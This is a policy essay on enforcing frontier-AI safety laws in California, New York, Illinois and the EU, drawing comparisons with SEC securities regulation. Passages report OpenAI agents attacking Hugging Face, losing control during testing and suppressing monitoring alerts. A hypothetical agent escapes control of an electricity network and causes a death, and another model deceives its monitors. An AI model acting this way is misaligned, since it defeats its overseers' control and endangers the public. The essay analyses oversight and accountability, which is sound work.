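Vague statements are hard to challenge even when a company is listed. In a 2021 case against Goldman Sachs, the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how generic a statement was when deciding whether it had affected the company's share price. One statement at issue was "our clients' interests always come first". An appeals court ended the class action in 2023. An AI developer's claim that safety is central to its mission would probably be just as hard to sue over.

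### What a developer could pay under the AI laws

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish or submit a required document, fail to report an incident, make a false statement or break their own framework. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The Illinois act also states that it gives private citizens no right to sue.

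New York and California lawmakers reduced the maximum penalties in their frontier AI laws before the laws took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's original limits as $10 million and $30 million. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that an earlier version of SB 53 had a $10 million limit, and that amendments also added an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

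The penalties in California and Illinois apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but these laws set no fine for failing to meet them.

From 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement about their owners and contacts. This is unusually strict for one missing document, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the penalty for failing to file the statement at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

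The European Union's fines are much larger. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information from them, and can impose the same fine for a misleading answer as for a breach of a safety duty. If necessary, it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

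Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.003% of that, while a penalty of 3% would be about $1 billion.

A company that cared only about money would break a rule if the gain exceeded the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by hiding a failed test and releasing its model two weeks early.

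| Sanction | Who can seek it | Largest amount | Chance of paying it that would cancel a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million | None is high enough |
| One repeat violation in New York or Illinois | That state's attorney general | $3 million | None is high enough |
| EU fine, using Anthropic's nine-month revenue | European Commission | About $1 billion | 5% |
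| Investor class action in the example above | Shareholders | $400 million | 12.5% |

Under SB 53, the fines would outweigh the gain only if the developer expected penalties for at least 50 separate violations. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a false claim that appears in a framework, a system card and a blog post could be one violation or three.

The SEC's penalties are often modest too. Its $343 million in penalties for 2026 averages about $1.5 million per new case, although many of those cases involved individuals or small firms. The larger difference is that the SEC can also take away the profit from a violation, which SB 53 doesn't provide for.

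Small fines can still influence a company, because its directors are not allowed to break the law deliberately, even when doing so is profitable. A Delaware judge applied this principle in 2011 to the directors of Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch mine, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. A penalty of any size would also help other plaintiffs and worry customers.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

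The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law's main duties began. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

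OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted that the framework was ambiguous, but said it had clarified it in the model's system card. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought that the framework was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

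SB 53's good-faith exception may not settle the dispute, because it covers a developer's reasonable statements about its compliance but not its separate duty to follow the framework. A court could therefore find that OpenAI honestly described its reading of the framework but still violated the framework. Companies also sometimes disagree with the SEC about accounting rules, but they did not write those rules, whereas OpenAI wrote its own framework.

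California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly resolved the complaint. In February, his office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta's first major case against a frontier developer over safety came from another event, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

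IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning it endangered a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

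These older laws have advantages over SB 53. The attack injured nobody, so it would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage or the agents' deception met the last item on the statute's list. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general need only show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, even if nobody lost money, so the law is one of the few ways to punish a false safety claim before anyone is hurt. It also covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

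Bonta seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but the total can be large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had counted individual brochures and other communications as separate violations, at $1,250 each.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

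Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Using developers' disclosures as evidence against them gives them a reason to look less carefully for failures, or to write less down. The SEC reduces this problem by treating companies more leniently if they report their own violations and cooperate, but SB 53 has no explicit rule of this kind.

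Other authorities are investigating too. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general is leading 15 states that have asked OpenAI for information about the attack. A senior official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception unless the company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. Separately, at least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm that its chatbot allegedly caused to users.

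### Different statements to different audiences

A developer may describe the same safeguard to a state agency, the public and investors. Pao and colleagues give the example of a transparency report describing an incident-reporting system for one family of models. If the chief executive then tells investors that the system covers everything customers build with those models, shareholders could use the report to challenge the claim. The attorney general could use a similar contradiction in a case under SB 53 or consumer law.

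Internal records can show what managers knew. According to Pao and colleagues, a new Connecticut law requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. If a company played down a risk described in these summaries, shareholders could argue that it had knowingly misled them.

Such cases are still few. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from about seven in 2023.

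Shareholders may also struggle to get the confidential documents that would prove a contradiction. Under a 1995 federal law, they generally cannot demand a company's records until a judge allows their complaint to proceed. In the Cruise case, the full account of the accident became public after California suspended the company's permit. Confidential AI incident reports may never become public, although an attorney general can read them from the start.

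Liability can also make safety statements less informative. Pao and colleagues advise companies to avoid technical terms in public where plain language will do, because courts can hold a company to a term's formal definition. Following this advice may protect investors from exaggerated claims. But a developer that replaces "passed 300 independent trials" with "tested extensively" reduces its legal risk by giving readers less information.

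### Employees who report their employers

A developer's own staff are the people most likely to know that its safety report is false. Under a 2010 law, people who report securities violations to the SEC can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. According to Legal 500, the SEC received about 26,000 tips in fiscal 2026 and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, an average of about $2.4 million each.

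SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers rewards. Even if it used the SEC's formula, a single penalty could never exceed the $1 million threshold for an award. A researcher at a frontier developer might have to risk a large salary and valuable shares to report a violation.

Instead, the law protects employees from retaliation. Its main protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence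 that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a serious but lawful danger would have less protection. Illinois has similar rules for safety staff, but its AI act lacks California's provisions on lawyers' fees and the burden of proof. The section list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't mention whistleblowers, although the state's general labour law protects them.

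The two systems overlap when a false safety statement could also mislead investors. American law prohibits fraud in the sale of both private and listed shares, so an employee of Anthropic or OpenAI could report such a statement to the SEC and might receive an award. But if the statement concealed a danger that did not matter to investors, the SEC would probably have no case.

### How long enforcement takes to develop

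It's too early to judge the AI laws by the number of penalties. SB 53's main duties have applied for less than a year, New York's and Illinois' have not begun, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines only since August. Securities fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, according to the text of the SEC's results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). California took about four months to sue OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

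Securities enforcement developed slowly. Congress created the SEC in 1934 but gave it a general power to seek civil penalties only in 1990. The Supreme Court decided *Basic v. Levinson* in 1988, and Congress created today's whistleblower programme in 2010. SB 53 included penalties and whistleblower protection from the start.

But the early securities laws, unlike the state AI laws, did not leave enforcement to the government alone. The 1933 Act let investors sue over false prospectuses, so private lawyers could keep bringing cases in 2026 while the SEC brought fewer. Nobody else can seek SB 53's penalties if the attorney general decides not to.

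If anyone could sue over a false safety report, developers would face weak claims as well as strong ones, and might publish as little as possible. The federal False Claims Act is a narrower model that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, even if they lost nothing themselves. Successful plaintiffs usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. A similar rule for AI could give employees a reason to expose a false report before it hurt anyone, but SB 53 currently caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so they would receive at most $300,000 for each.

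## When one jurisdiction can accept another's report

A developer that must report to California, New York, Illinois and the EU would save work if each authority accepted a report written for another. But an authority that does so loses some of its own chances to find a false statement. The SEC has accepted this tradeoff twice, for Canadian prospectuses in 1991 and for foreign companies' IFRS accounts in 2007, and explained each time what it was relying on.

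### Canadian prospectuses in 1991

A Canadian company that wanted to sell shares in both Canada and the United States used to prepare documents under two sets of rules and wait for two reviews. Some companies avoided the expense by excluding their American shareholders from an offer. The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS) let eligible companies use one set of documents. *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System and Other Cross-Border Offerings* (Bloomenthal and Wolff, 1992) explains that each country agreed to accept documents that certain companies prepare, and regulators review, under the other country's law. The SEC does not ordinarily review the Canadian filing, so a registration can take effect in as few as three or four business days (MLT Aikins, *Leveraging the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*).

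Breeden (1991) gave his reasons in *Opening Statement*, delivered at the meeting where the system was adopted. He said the two countries' rules differed in detail, but both aimed to give investors enough information to make a decision. He considered Canada's accounting and auditing standards vital because Americans would be relying on Canadian accounts. American antifraud law would still apply to anything a Canadian company sold in the United States, and regulators in the two countries had agreed to exchange investigative information.

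The SEC extended this trust only to some companies. To use the most general form, a company needed 36 months of reporting to a Canadian regulator, a market value of at least C$360 million and at least C$75 million of shares held by outside investors. It also had to reconcile its accounts to US GAAP if it was selling shares or risky debt, but not if it was selling investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. Breeden said this was because share buyers compare companies' earnings closely, while lenders to a sound company have less need to.

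### International accounts in 2007

By 2007, about 100 countries required or allowed IFRS. In *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), the SEC dropped its requirement that foreign companies using IFRS reconcile their accounts to US GAAP. The two sets of rules still produced different profit figures. The SEC considered whether IFRS were high-quality standards from a sound process and whether investors could use the resulting accounts, but it did not require any particular degree of similarity to US GAAP.

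This depended heavily on the IASB. The SEC called the board's governance, independence and long-term survival significant considerations. Several investors objected that the board relied partly on voluntary contributions, and the SEC pointed to plans for steadier funding.

SEC staff had also reviewed annual reports from more than 100 foreign companies that used IFRS, and the problems they found seemed no more widespread or serious than those in US GAAP accounts. Regulators shared a database of their decisions on IFRS, and the SEC and its European counterparts had agreed to consult each other to avoid conflicting conclusions. SEC staff continued to review the filings themselves, unlike under the Canadian arrangement.

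Some of the roughly 125 letters the SEC received opposed the change. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and others argued that the reconciliations still showed large differences in important figures and helped auditors find mistakes. The SEC answered that working directly on the IASB's funding and on cooperation between regulators would do more good than keeping the reconciliations.

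However, the SEC accepted only IFRS as issued by the IASB, and a company's auditor must confirm that the accounts comply with that text. European companies that had used the EU's version, which left out part of the standard on financial instruments, were allowed for two years to reconcile to the full IFRS text instead of to US GAAP. Few companies relied on the omission, but the SEC thought that accepting local versions would do less to encourage a single standard.

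### The same conditions applied to AI

| What the SEC relied on | Canada, 1991 | IFRS, 2007 | AI safety reports, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rules | Same purpose, different details | Two high-quality standards, growing closer | Partly met: the three states use similar wording, but the EU covers more models and harms |
| A trusted standard-setter | Established Canadian accounting standards | The IASB | Absent: developers set their own thresholds |
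| Independent audit | Canadian auditing standards | An auditor confirms compliance with the full IFRS text | Absent: Illinois' duty starts in 2028 |
| Review by a regulator | Canadian regulators | SEC staff | Partly met: the AI Office receives full reports, but California assigns nobody to review frameworks routinely |
| Cooperation between regulators | Exchange of investigative information | A shared database and regular consultation | Partly met: California may send incident reports to the federal government |
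| Domestic antifraud law | Still applies | Still applies | Met, although state penalties are small |
| Experience | 36 months of reporting by each company | Thousands of companies using IFRS for over two years | Absent: California's duties are less than a year old |

The states' rules are similar enough that most reports would look alike. Europe's rules differ more, partly because the EU's threshold for training compute is a tenth of the American one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites May 2026 estimates that put three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the two. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the estimates probably miss some models. American law requires no report for a model between the thresholds, so the EU's AI Office would have no American report to accept.

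California law provides only a narrow basis for cooperation with other jurisdictions. SB 53 lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The list does not mention foreign authorities, and "state agencies" probably means California's own agencies rather than those of New York or Illinois.

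The antifraud condition is the easiest to meet because an authority can accept a foreign report and still punish lies in it. SB 53's ban on false statements is not limited to documents filed in California, so on its face it also covers a false statement to the AI Office. However, California might never see a confidential European report.

Some of the missing experience will come with time, although time alone will not produce a standard-setter. A developer that has reported since the first day of each law will have a 36-month record in the EU in August 2028 and in California in January 2029.

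### Relying on another authority's trust

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its new model falls below the developer's own threshold for help with biological weapons, and California accepts the report. If the two jurisdictions shared a threshold and an independent auditor had checked the claim, California would be relying on a rule it knew and on the auditor's work. Without a shared threshold and an audit, California is relying on the AI Office's judgement that the developer is credible. If the AI Office had no time to examine the claim, California is relying on the developer alone, and could have got the same assurance by asking the developer directly.

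Separate reviews also catch mistakes that a single review would miss. Suppose each of four authorities has a 60% chance of noticing a serious error in a report. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4^4, or about 2.6%. If three of them rely on the fourth, the chance rises to 40%.

The real difference is probably smaller, because four officials who read the same developer's summary will tend to overlook the same things, and few people are qualified to judge a model's ability to help with a weapon. If pooling the four authorities' experts raised the chance of catching the error to 90%, one joint review could be better than four weak ones that overlapped heavily. The case for acceptance is therefore much stronger if the authorities put the resources they save into a better review than if three of them stop reading the reports.

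### When acceptance ends

An authority can withdraw its acceptance if the reasons for it no longer hold. In September 2025, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins told a conference in Paris that if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding", one of the premises of the 2007 decision "may no longer be valid", IPE reported. He said the SEC might then need to review the decision, but he did not propose reversing it. According to Thomson Reuters, Atkins had voted for the 2007 rule as a commissioner, and the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB, still depends heavily on voluntary contributions. Linklaters' *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile to U.S. GAAP* links his concern to the foundation's other commitments, which include paying for a board that writes sustainability standards.

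The SEC is also reconsidering which companies should get special treatment as foreign, and asked for comments in its *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025). The existing concessions were based on the assumption that foreign companies faced robust regulation at home and that their shares traded mainly there, as Pinsent Masons explains. But in the 2023 financial year, about 55% of the foreign companies reporting to the SEC had little or no trading in their shares outside the United States, according to Katten. The SEC's options include requiring more foreign trading and creating new arrangements like the Canadian one.

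Davies' *Concept Release* (2025) warns that some Canadian companies could lose access to the MJDS if the SEC narrows its definition of a foreign company, although companies that use the MJDS are not the target. Mondaq's *Client Update* says the SEC's agenda listed October 2026 as the expected date for a proposal.

Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so California would be a natural home regulator for both. But a developer could create a similar problem by setting up a subsidiary wherever the rules were lightest and asking other authorities to accept the reports it made there. The MJDS limits this by requiring a company to be genuinely Canadian and to have a record with a Canadian regulator. An AI arrangement could require the home authority to receive the unredacted report and confirm that its staff had examined it.

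### One incident under four sets of rules

Incident reports are a good test of whether one document could serve every jurisdiction, because they are short and urgent. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent helps run a European electricity network, using a model covered by all four sets of rules. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer discovers that the agent has escaped its operator's control and damaged several transformers beyond repair. A hospital has lost power and a patient has died. The agent can still access the network's controls, so more people are in danger.

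All three states treat a loss of control that causes a death as a critical safety incident. In the EU, both the death and the lasting damage to infrastructure would make it a serious incident. The developer would have to meet the reporting deadlines below, which come from SB 53 and, for New York, Illinois and the EU code, from CSIS.

| Latest time to report | Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
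| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California, New York and Illinois |
| Wednesday 3 March | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU code |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | 72 hours, for any critical safety incident | New York |
| Thursday 11 March | 10 days, for a death | EU code, if there were no damage to infrastructure |
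| Tuesday 16 March | 15 days, for any critical safety incident | California and Illinois |

In California, the developer gives the 24-hour warning to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, but must still report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

One report sent to every authority on Tuesday morning would meet all these deadlines. It would be incomplete, but California allows developers to amend a report when they learn more, and the EU code expects follow-up reports. A developer can therefore meet different deadlines by working to the shortest one.

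Much of the content could be the same too. The date, the short description and the note on whether internal use was involved could go to every recipient unchanged. The EU code calls for more, including the chain of events, the harm to victims and the developer's response, and the states could receive that extra detail as well. Only the reasons the event qualifies as an incident need a separate answer for each law, because the laws define incidents differently.

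Those definitions are a bigger obstacle than the deadlines, as a few changes to the example show.

| What happens instead | Three American states | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrecks the transformers, but nobody is hurt | Not reportable, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion or the agent's deception of its developer meets the statutory test | Reportable within 2 days |
| A thief copies the model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
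| During internal use, a model deceives its monitors in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, and staff stop it before it does harm | Reportable | Probably not reportable, because none of the listed harms has occurred |

California and the EU each list some reportable incidents that the other does not. If California accepted European reports in place of its own, it could stop hearing about models that deceive their monitors, and the AI Office could miss thefts of model weights if it accepted Californian reports.

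Even within SB 53, the whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than the reporting rules do. Its definition includes thefts of model weights that result only in property damage.

A common form could list every type of event that any of the four laws covers. The developer would tick the ones that applied and send the form to all four authorities, including any that could not legally demand it. Developers would therefore report slightly more than each law requires. SB 53 already encourages them to report incidents that it does not require them to report, such as those involving models below the compute threshold.

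### Existing equivalence rules

SB 53 has a limited equivalence rule for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then tell the office that it intends to follow the federal standards instead.

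California could still punish a developer that chose the federal rule and broke it, because the breach would also violate SB 53 and the attorney general could seek the usual penalty. The Office of Emergency Services must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. The clause resembles the SEC's approach to Canadian companies in that acceptance depends on the other system's quality and domestic enforcement continues.

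Canadian companies must still file their documents with the SEC, but the clause lets California designate a federal rule that doesn't require developers to send the state a copy of an incident report. California could therefore find out about an incident later than the federal government, or not at all. State officials could avoid this by designating only a federal rule that requires the federal agency to share reports with the state.

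The clause also applies only to incident reports. Developers would still have to publish a safety framework and transparency reports under California's rules, and submit summaries of internal-use risks to the state. Reports to New York, Illinois or the EU cannot qualify, because the office may designate only federal rules. A broader Illinois bill would let developers rely on EU rules, but the state enacted a different one.

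The EU's AI Act allows testing bodies in another country to assess high-risk systems, such as some medical software, for the European market if the EU has an agreement with that country. The rule does not cover developers' reports on general-purpose models.

SB 53 may bring definitions closer together. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update terms such as "frontier model". It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where this suits the act's purposes.

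### What authorities could accept now

Authorities could begin by accepting another jurisdiction's document without accepting its conclusions. This already happens to some extent among the three states, because a developer can write one framework that meets the strictest wording in any of their laws and one system card that includes every item they require.

The AI Office could take many facts from the same system card, such as the model's release date, the tests the developer ran, the number of trials and the role of outside evaluators. These facts mean the same in the EU as in California, and an official can ask for the records behind them. The same is not true of the developer's conclusion that the model falls below a capability threshold the developer set itself.

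The SEC made a similar distinction in 1991 when it stopped requiring reconciliation to US accounting rules for investment-grade debt but kept the requirement for shares. An AI authority could accept facts about tests from another jurisdiction and still do its own review of any claim that a model is safe enough to release. Developers would have somewhat less paperwork but would still have to answer four sets of questions about their most serious risks.

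### A single American standard

Congress could remove much of the duplication inside the United States by passing one national law. CSIS thinks the content of such a law is becoming clearer. It compared six state bills, the EU code, a proposal from Anthropic and the commitments that 20 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. All of them called for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. They differed on which models, harms and companies to cover, and on whether outsiders should evaluate the models.

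Agreement among nine documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people and companies influenced them. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report that inspired SB 53 and was vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU code's rules on transparency. CSIS acknowledges these connections and describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept. It recommends that Congress learn from the states' experiments instead of treating them as an obstacle.

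Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers the minimum far too low. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, it welcomes the act as a first step for transparency but objects that nobody systematically verifies compliance. The act also sets no minimum standard, so a developer's framework could state that the developer does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. A developer could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. And if it found that a model already in use posed a catastrophic risk, SB 53 itself would not require it to address that risk.

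Illinois has since partly answered the first objection by requiring an audit. ARI cited New York's original RAISE Act as a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and restricted the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but an amendment has since brought that act much closer to California's.

ARI argues that states can correct a mistake in a law more easily than Congress can. State legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, so California can update SB 53 fairly quickly. Congress can take years to amend a law even when its members broadly agree. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which models the law covers and what developers must report. Without this power, a single national standard could be harder to fix than several inconsistent state ones.

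The US Constitution also lets Congress override, or preempt, state laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. As of June 2026, according to CSIS, the country still had no federal AI framework. An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but under the act's own terms, it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

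Federal preemption would go further than acceptance. When California accepts a federal incident report, it keeps its own law and can withdraw its acceptance if federal standards weaken. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law and overrode state laws, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place, and no state could restore it.

Securities law suggests a compromise. In 1996, Congress stopped states from requiring their own registration of securities listed on the main national exchanges, but left them free to prosecute fraud. A federal AI law could similarly require one national report while letting state attorneys general sue over false statements in it. But by 1996, the SEC had been reading companies' reports for more than sixty years. No federal agency yet has comparable experience with AI safety reports, so Congress would need to create an agency to review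 them, or give an existing one the staff and powers to do so, before it could safely bar states from requiring their own.
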